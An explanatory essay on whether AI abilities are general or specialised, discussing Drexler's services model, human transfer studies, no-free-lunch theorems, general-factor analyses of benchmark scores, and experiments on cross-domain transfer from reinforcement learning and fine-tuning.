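He suggests picturing all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile covering part of it. A service that plays Go is a very small tile, and a translator is a larger one somewhere else. When a customer asks for something in a gap between tiles, a development service can train a new system to fill it. This takes time and data the first time and much less afterwards. So if you asked an engineering service how to win over a tired manager, you might have to wait for another service to be built, and the people running the system could see this happening.

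That is reassuring for safety, but abilities could arrive one at a time and still arrive very quickly. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, and he sees no obvious limit to how fast this could go.

One part of Drexler's picture has held up poorly. He expected diminishing returns from trying to make a single system cover the whole range of human knowledge, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what this could even mean. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that his report neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It says the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, they start from a model that has already learned something about nearly every task. *Reframing Superintelligence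 LLMs 4 years*, a restatement of Drexler's model after the arrival of language models, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That remains possible, but many of the services may now be the same model with different instructions.

Drexler argues that a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering, and that training it to translate well and efficiently would keep it focused on translating. Even if he is right, a translator that knows so much chemistry might need very little further training to do a chemist's work.

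### What happens when people practise one skill?

Schools used to teach Latin partly because people believed it trained the mind for everything else. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of belief in 1901. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of paper rectangles until they had become much better at it. They also improved at judging other shapes and larger sizes, but by much less, although it might all seem like one skill. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks have identical elements. These elements are quite similar to shared subproblems, but Thorndike and Woodworth found that tasks had fewer in common than people had assumed.

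Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, a psychologist and international chess master, have since combined the results of many studies in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The table gives the average effects. An effect size of 1 means training raised the average score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much children's scores normally vary. With an effect of 0.34, the average trained child would do better than about 63% of untrained children, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

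| Training | What the tests measured | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (2016 analysis) | Mathematics, reading and other cognitive skills | 0.34 |
| Music (2017 analysis) | Cognitive and school skills | 0.16 |
| Working memory (2017 analysis) | Other memory tasks | 0.46 |
| Working memory (2017 analysis) | Reasoning, mathematics, reading and other distant skills | 0.12 |
| Music (2020 analysis, after allowing for study quality) | Cognitive and school skills | About 0 |

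None of the studies behind the respectable-looking result for chess had an ideal design. Many compared children who got chess lessons with children who got nothing new. The chess players may have done better because they had an enthusiastic teacher, or because they knew adults expected them to improve. A better study assigns children at random and gives the comparison group some other new activity. Sala and Gobet found that the effect shrank as study design improved, and in their 2020 analysis of music, which covered 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children, it vanished. They concluded that far transfer rarely happens.

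A 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon supports Hanson's view of what an expert has learned. They briefly showed people chess positions and asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. A master did far better than a novice when the positions came from real games, but lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Years of chess had taught the master a huge number of familiar patterns, which improved the master's memory for chess but not for other things.

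People can still have a broad ability to learn even if practice in one skill helps little with another. Suppose a girl needs 1,000 hours of practice to play chess well and 1,000 hours to play the violin well. If she learns chess first, the violin still takes her 1,000 hours, so there has been no transfer. Yet she could have learned either, or hundreds of other skills, and a chimpanzee couldn't learn any of them in a lifetime. The studies measure whether practice in one skill shortens the practice needed for the next, whereas the argument from humans and chimpanzees is about what makes people able to learn either skill.

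For an AI, both matter, and so does how fast it learns. Even if being good at engineering didn't help it learn psychology, it could become good at psychology in a day if it got through the equivalent of 1,000 hours of study in that time.

It is also unclear how far results from schoolchildren apply to machines. By the time children join a chess club, they have spent years learning to plan, pay attention and correct mistakes, so they may learn little from chess that is useful elsewhere. A system that starts from nothing could gain much more from its first few subjects. The training in these studies is also short and narrow, whereas pretraining a language model on text about nearly everything is more like going to school. School does seem to have a broad effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by about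 one to five points.

### No free lunch

Some researchers think there is a mathematical reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists. David Wolpert proved several "no free lunch" theorems in the 1990s, including one with William Macready. For learning, the idea is that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no method of predicting unseen cases does better on average than any other.

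The smallest example has two inputs and two possible outputs. Suppose an island has red berries and blue berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. That makes 2² = 4 possible islands. You have seen someone eat a red berry, so you know whether red is safe, and you have to guess about blue. You could follow one of only four fixed rules.

| Red | Blue | Guess the same as red | Guess the opposite of red | Always guess safe | Always guess poisonous |
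|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right on two of the four islands. A cleverer rule can't do better, because whatever you learn about red leaves two possible islands, which differ on blue. Choosing between the rules by coin toss is also right half the time. The same is true with more inputs, because for any case you haven't seen, exactly half of the patterns that fit your data give one answer and the rest give the other.

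The usual reply is that some possible tasks are more likely to come up than others. If berries on the same island tend to be alike, we might give the two islands where they match a 40% chance each and the other two 10% each. Guessing that the other berry is the same as the red one is then right 80% of the time, and guessing the opposite is right 20% of the time. A learner who has noticed that berries tend to be alike can therefore do much better than chance.

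Counting the possible patterns shows how strange the theorem's assumption is. If you describe each berry by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of berry and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways for them to be safe or poisonous, a number with 309 digits. You couldn't describe nearly any of these patterns much more briefly than by listing every answer. No one could learn such a pattern or would have much reason to try. The tasks people care about come from a world where the same physics applies to bridges and bones, and people have fairly similar motives. The theorem proves that a learner needs some assumptions about its tasks, but it doesn't establish whether one set of assumptions would be good enough for both engineering and psychology.

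Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue that a truly general AI is not feasible. They also argue that a system that spends limited energy on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because each of those tasks would get almost nothing. They expect markets to favour specialists for similar reasons, just as natural selection often favours animals that suit one way of life. The energy argument is good if energy spent on one task is of no use for the others. But if tasks share a lot of their mental work, a system could spend energy once and benefit many times, so the argument assumes much of what the two sides disagree about.

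### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the paper, had argued publicly in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that calling it general makes no sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

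Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. A modern programmer can easily write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. Even if a brain could compute anything given unlimited time, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

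They are right about the fraction, as the berries show, but most of what it leaves out is jumble. Chess is a better example because people do care about it. It shows that a broad learner can be much worse than a specialist, but not that the learner is narrow. Carlsen's brain did not evolve for chess, and unlike the chess program, he could have become a reasonably good lawyer or plumber with different practice.

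Much of this dispute is about the word "general." The paper describes people as able to do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things," which is nearly what the Arbital page meant by general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for more of this ability. They propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

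## Do AI systems' scores in different fields rise together, and what would that show?

Developers have given hundreds of language models many of the same tests, and models that are good at coding also tend to be good at biology. Explaining why is much harder, and the correlation alone doesn't show whether learning one subject helped with the other.

### From school marks to a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' marks in different school subjects. Pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. The psychologist Richard Haier recounts on the Lex Fridman Podcast that all the correlations were positive, which suggested that a common factor influenced marks in every subject. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

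The simplest version of the idea is an equation for one pupil's score on one test:

x = λg + e

Here x is the score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The pupil's general level, g, is the same for every test. The test's loading, λ, is how strongly the test reflects that general level. Everything else that affected the score, such as a talent for that subject or a lucky guess, is included in e.

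Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and French a loading of 0.7. If a pupil's general level is one standard deviation above average, the equation predicts that she will score 0.9 in mathematics and 0.7 in French. If she scores only 0.4 in French, her remainder is −0.3. When the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between the two subjects is the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The square of a subject's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the general level. That share is 81% for mathematics and 49% for French, an average of 65%.

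In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the largest common dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. He distinguishes this statistical pattern, which researchers have found repeatedly, from the disputed claim that a single mental capacity causes it.

### Models as pupils

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. To look for a general factor in AI, researchers analyse models' scores on benchmarks as they would pupils' marks in school subjects. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) did this with ten widely used benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which included some benchmarks that imitate paid work.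 In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 109,564 questions, though their main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
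| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

We shouldn't read much into which of these percentages is highest, because the researchers used different methods and tests. The number of tests also affects the percentages. Even if the tests were unrelated, the largest dimension would account for at least 20% of the variation across five tests and at least about 8% across twelve. All four results are far above the minimum for their number of tests.

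The pattern also holds between fields. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so changing the subject makes little difference.

This makes a model's scores fairly predictable. Krumdick and colleagues used a new model's answers to just 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of under seven percentage points.

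### Can scores rise together without any transfer?

Suppose four laboratories each build two separate systems, one for mathematics and one for coding. The first laboratory spends 1 unit of effort on each system, the second spends 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4. Each unit adds 10 points to a mathematics score or 15 points to a coding score.

| Laboratory | Units spent on each system | Mathematics score | Coding score |
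|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 45 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 60 |

The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor, the size of a laboratory's budget, accounts for all of the variation. Yet no ability has transferred from mathematics to coding, since the mathematics systems were not trained on any code. If laboratory A spent four units on mathematics and left its coding system alone, its mathematics score would rise to 40 and its coding score would stay at 15. Anyone who relied on the correlation would have expected a coding score of 60.

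Real language models learn all their subjects in one network, so transfer between subjects is possible. But their scores could correlate just as strongly if the network learned each subject separately. Only a training experiment, such as the comparison between two copies of one model, can show whether transfer occurs.

### What else could raise all the scores at once?

One possible reason scores rise together is model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, including spotting sarcasm, counting objects and following a chain of logic. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he controlled for size, measured by the number of adjustable values in each network. He concluded that the general factor behind these correlations is best explained as a proxy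 for size, though he added that his data can't establish causes. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models and also found that the general factor rose steadily with size. However, they used the same leaderboard as Kearns, so their finding is not really independent support. Many models on the leaderboard are also modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than the number of models suggests.

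A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size can't be the whole explanation. Size's effect could also involve transfer. A larger network might do better at everything because it has room to learn more about each subject separately, or because it has learned better general methods. Hanson would find the first explanation more natural and Yudkowsky the second, and Kearns's results fit both.

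Scores can also rise together because models improve over time. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, but this wouldn't show that spelling helps people jump. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share of variation on one dimension fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in his leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although his sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero.

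But adjusting for time can remove too much. If laboratories discovered a training method in 2024 that made models better at everything, only later models would have it, so the adjustment would hide much of the effect that people who expect broad gains are looking for.

Laboratories also train on much of the same internet text and know which benchmarks they will be judged on. A laboratory with more money, much like laboratory D, can buy medical data, build coding exercises and commission mathematics problems in the same year.

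Finally, the tests overlap, since nearly all of them require a model to understand written instructions and answer in the right form. Hardy and colleagues tried six ways of arranging abilities, some with a general factor and some without, and found that questions from different benchmarks were more closely related than any of the six could explain. It isn't obvious how to interpret this overlap. If a medical exam and a coding test both require keeping track of a long list of conditions, a critic could call that a flaw in the tests, but it is also a good example of a shared subproblem.

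Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more science, and the science teaches her words that make the next book easier. Over the years her abilities rise together, although no single capacity is behind them. Mutualism explains the general factor by transfer between abilities, while Spearman explained it by a common cause. Either of these can produce the same correlations, and so can money, as in the example of the four laboratories.

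### What has fallen?

Krakauer compared two groups of seven models on the same five benchmarks and found that one number described the differences between models less well in the later group. One dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among those released in the following six months. The models' scores kept rising, though the paper's title could suggest that they had become less capable.

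Krakauer thinks this happened because laboratories began to specialise. Earlier, nearly all of them took the same approach, making larger models and training them on more text. Later, some put more work into areas such as coding or long chains of reasoning. Among four models from the later period, one dimension accounted for only 64% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, but he accepts that four models are too few to establish anything.

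Specialisation is a plausible reason for the fall from 92% to 77%, but higher scores could also explain it. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. As models approach full marks, their scores can differ less, so luck and badly written questions account for more of the remaining differences. Two groups of seven models aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Krakauer also argues that improving at one thing now comes partly at the expense of others. After he removed the general dimension from the scores, the correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method almost guarantees such a result. His five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, so removing the general dimension is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders then add up to zero, so a model that is above its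 average on one test must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally on all five tests, their average correlation must be exactly −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

Competition mathematics scores correlated with advanced science scores, while primary-school arithmetic scores correlated with coding scores. Since the two kinds of mathematics fell into different groups, the grouping may reflect the difficulty of the tests more than their subjects.

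Even if laboratories are specialising, their models' skills may still help each other. Suppose each of four laboratories has five units of effort to divide between mathematics and coding, and every unit adds one point in its own subject and half a point in the other. A laboratory that puts one unit into mathematics and four into coding scores 1 + 2 = 3 in mathematics and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 in coding. A laboratory that does the opposite scores 4.5 and 3. The other two, which split their effort two to three and three to two, score 3.5 and 4, and 4 and 3.5. The correlation between mathematics and coding scores is exactly −1, even though work on each subject substantially improves the other. A general factor can therefore weaken because developers have changed how they divide their effort, even if one subject helps another as much as before.

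### Is one number enough?

Zhu examined whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general skill at tests. Their tasks include professional assignments, work at a computer's command line and customer service. He used two methods and got different answers.

In the structural test, Zhu adjusted for release date and checked whether the four work benchmarks had something in common, a separate factor, that they didn't share with the rest. By the rule he had fixed in advance, the data supported only one factor for all the benchmarks, and no separate one for the work benchmarks.

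For the predictive test, he hid one work benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and summarising them with three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement is small, and the average did better when he used methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall. Three factors also predicted most of the ordinary benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information wasn't specific to paid work.

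The tests therefore give different results on whether a single number captures everything useful. They can differ because, with only 96 models, a second factor has to be quite strong to pass the structural test, while a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions. Other researchers have found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, partly because they used different rules for what counts as a factor. Most of a typical model's skill at paid work can be predicted from its other scores, but the eleven benchmarks used to predict it always included the other three work benchmarks, so Zhu's result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict that skill.

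### How can the same models be so uneven?

Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong general factor and large gaps. They gave ten models, most of them from 2025, versions of tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and loses marks for reopening a box it should have ruled out. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

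Another test used grids of patterns with one piece missing. People got about 81% right with pictures and about 44% right with a version made of letters and symbols, while the models tended to do better with the symbols. The models' scores on the picture version were almost unrelated to their average on general benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. This correlation is very imprecise because it comes from so few models, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but a high average did not guarantee a good score with pictures.

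Training can also produce uneven results. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the instruction-following benchmark that the general factor didn't explain. The same models tended to do worse on the corresponding part of a "soft reasoning" benchmark, which includes solving murder mysteries. The researchers suggest a possible trade-off, although the soft reasoning result varied a lot with the questions they sampled.

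These gaps are compatible with a strong general factor, partly because a correlation doesn't depend on the tests' average scores. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a text test and 10, 20 and 30 on a picture test, the correlation is 1, yet each model scores 60 points lower with pictures. Researchers usually put every test on a common scale before looking for factors, which removes from the data any weakness that all the models share.

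A model's scores on two tests can also differ more than one might expect from a figure like 75%. If the general level accounts for 75% of the variation on each test, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5. If the remainders on the two tests are unrelated, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.7. On the scale of a human IQ test, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that is nearly 11 points, and about a third of models would have a gap at least that large.

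The choice of tests can also hide gaps. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of his main analysis because requiring it would have cut his sample from 96 to at most 66. This was statistically sensible, but it removed a kind of task on which models have been unusually weak. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also found a pattern in the variation in scores that its general dimension did not explain, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models.

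### Are we comparing pigeons with pigeons?

The Arbital page *General intelligence* argues that studying differences between people is the wrong way to find what separates humans from chimpanzees. It compares this to trying to build the first flying machine by measuring how well individual pigeons fly and calculating a "Fly-Q" for each. Studying how birds stay in the air at all would be much more useful. Every healthy pigeon has wings, so wings would hardly show up in a study of why some pigeons fly better than others. The page does accept that a general factor in people is some evidence for general intelligence.

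Nearly all language models also use the same basic kind of network and learn from similar text. If that design lets them learn so many subjects, comparing them with one another could completely fail to show this, because they all have it. Comparing today's models with those of several years ago is a little more like comparing species, but size, data and effort have all grown since then, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

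If the engineering AI's developers built it in the usual way, we could use the general factor to make a reasonable guess about its ability in psychology from its engineering scores. But if they took an ordinary model and gave it an enormous amount of extra practice on turbine blades, they would be in the same position as laboratory A after it quadrupled its spending on mathematics. The correlation among other models would then be a poor guide to what else their model could do.

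## Does training a model in one field make it better in others?

Researchers have tested for transfer by training a copy of a model in only one field and comparing its scores in other fields with the original's. Most of these experiments use mathematics instead of engineering, because a program can mark the answers. They also use open models, which anyone can download and train further.

### Mathematics practice and the Transferability Index

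In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage).

To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the average relative gain, G, on a group of n tests:

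G = (1/n) × Σ (score after − score before) / score before

The index divides the gain in another group by the gain in mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × G(other group) / G(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the model's relative improvement on the other group of tasks was half its relative improvement in mathematics. A negative index means that the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

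Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
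| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| **Average, mathematics** | | | **1.76** |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.01 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.14 |
| **Average, non-reasoning** | | | **0.52** |

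Before rounding, the averages are 1.759 and 0.516, so the index is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = 29.3. Most of the index comes from CoQA, where the model's starting score was very low. Without that test, the index would be about 5.

The researchers trained a second copy on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate solutions written by a larger model. It did nearly as well as the first on the AIME, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its non-reasoning index was −41.2. AI researchers call this forgetting, the loss of an old ability during training on something else.

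A third copy imitated solutions that the larger model wrote with its long "thinking" mode switched off. It improved only a little at mathematics and got worse at coding, yet its index for other reasoning was 741.5. The index was so high because the copy's planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3% and the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small. The size of the index is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

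The sign of the index, which shows whether a model improved or got worse, is more informative. Of the 15 models Huan and colleagues list, 14 improved on other reasoning tasks. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved.

A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model to copy everything in another writer's text, including habits unrelated to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards its own better attempts, so it can leave more of the model's other behaviour unchanged. Huan and colleagues asked both kinds of model to write a resignation email. Training had changed the ranking of 14 word fragments in the reinforcement-learning model's email and 158 in the imitation-trained model's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively," which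 are more useful for working through a proof than for writing an email.

### Which fields gain from practice elsewhere?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested training in six fields, using 3,000 practice problems from each. The fields were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation," which mostly meant working out what a program would do without running it. They trained separate copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

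Qwen improved at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on something else, but it hardly improved at logic, simulation or working with tables unless it was trained on them directly. Training in other fields also raised its scores much more on easy mathematics and coding tests than on hard ones. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could elicit what it had already learned.

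*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Each row of the table gives the gains for a separate copy of the model, in percentage points.

| Field practised | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
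| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on logic problems about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie raised its mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as training it on mathematics. The similar gains may mean that neither kind of training taught the model much mathematics. Perhaps both just got it to write out its working.

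The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored only 8–11% before training, presumably because it often failed to give an answer in the required form. After mathematics practice it reached 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the gain is no evidence that the model had become better at science.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, reported some of the most striking transfer. They built a library of programs that generate and mark an almost unlimited supply of puzzles, and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve following or devising a procedure, raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The paper gives these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, but they are percentage points. The algebra score more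 than doubled, and the geometry score rose about 28-fold.

Here too, something other than knowledge of the practised field seems to have carried over. After practising games, the model solved only 3.3% of problems from a game it hadn't practised, up from none. Yet a model trained on games gained 21.8 points in algebra. Some of that gain may have come from better formatting, because the training also rewarded answers in the right format, and a marking program may miss a correct answer in the wrong format. Some other scores fell slightly. Algebra practice, for example, lowered the score on a set of abstract pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

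### Why can the same practice have opposite effects?

The order of training can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of their model only on science, and it scored 38.3% on the science test. When they then trained it on mathematics, its science score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A copy trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8% on science. It also did better on mathematics, scoring 83.3% compared with 77.8% for the first copy.

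When a model trained on science and logic one after the other, its logic score fell whichever came first. But when the researchers mixed mathematics, science and logic problems together, the model scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Training in one field can therefore help or harm another, depending on how the training is scheduled. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varied sharply with the field practised, and proposed choosing training problems partly by how much they improve performance in other fields. After further training, an existing list of a model's abilities could overstate or understate what it can do.

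The starting model matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Test | Qwen before and after (%) | Gemma before and after (%) |
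|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google had already tuned this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen came straight from pretraining. Qwen started well behind Gemma on planning and common sense about time but finished fairly close to it. Training on mathematics may have given Qwen some of the habits that Gemma already had. Gemma also improved only slightly at mathematics, so there was less improvement to carry over to other fields.

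The results for Qwen also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, who trained the same model and found small improvements in following instructions and spotting made-up facts. In the newer experiment, both scores fell by nearly seven points. This may be partly because the newer experiment trained the model for 200 steps instead of 140. The testing methods must have differed too, because the untrained model scored 54.3% on planning in one experiment and 10.7% in the other. Most of the planning gain that Huan and colleagues found may therefore have come from the way they asked the questions.

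Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, though imitation (supervised fine-tuning) usually caused more. After imitation training, both Qwen and Gemma scored zero at spotting made-up facts. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form, and the scores don't show how much ability they had lost. Imitation sometimes did better. On graduate-level science, the Qwen copy trained by imitation scored 56.1%, nearly nine points above the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

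### Does training teach a skill or draw it out?

Training can raise a model's score in two main ways. It may teach the model something new, or it may make the model more likely to use a skill it already had from pretraining. If the engineering AI gives better psychological advice after a month of turbine design, more thorough testing could have found that skill beforehand only if the model already had it.

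A common test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, the model will nearly always fail on a single try and look as if it can't solve the problem, but it has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning seems to have made correct solutions more common without adding any that the original model could not produce.

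Changing how a model's answers begin can improve its results as much as reinforcement learning does. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. It normally solved 42% of a set of mathematics problems. When they left the model unchanged but made each answer begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay," it solved 78%, slightly more than the 75% it reached after reinforcement learning.

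The explanation was that, late in the model's training but before any reinforcement learning, its developers had added worked solutions written by other AI systems, and 83% of these began with "Okay." To test this, Wang and colleagues retrained the model from an earlier point, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the added text. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

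This could explain why logic practice raised the mathematics score of Yang and colleagues' model. If the model could already work through a mathematics problem but rarely did so, any training that encouraged careful working could have raised its score. An ability that later training doesn't target may also have been taught deliberately earlier. Olmo's developers had included worked solutions on purpose, so later training could draw out the reasoning those solutions taught.

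Making a model begin its answer with "Alright" helps less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model on 120 AIME problems, of which it solved 10.0% before reinforcement learning and 19.3% afterwards. Making the original model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, which recovered about 35% of the gain. The researchers then let the original model write the answers, but replaced its word fragment wherever the trained model preferred a different one. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

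It's hard to say whether those few choices amount to a new skill. A chess coach who corrects one move in 25 may be making the only difficult decisions in the game. But the original model could continue correctly after each correction, so it must already have been able to do most of the work.

### What would distinguish the two explanations?

Counting successes over many tries can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model can succeed by luck, especially when there are only a few possible answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model 1,024 tries at each question in the graduate-level science test, and it got every question right at least once. Each question had only four options, so this result doesn't show expertise in physics.

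A model may start solving a problem after training without having gained a new skill. Suppose it already has a method that works but uses it only once in 10,000 tries. In 1,024 tries, it has about a 10% chance of success. If training makes it use the method once in 100 tries, it will almost certainly succeed within 1,024 tries. Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower its success rate over many tries.

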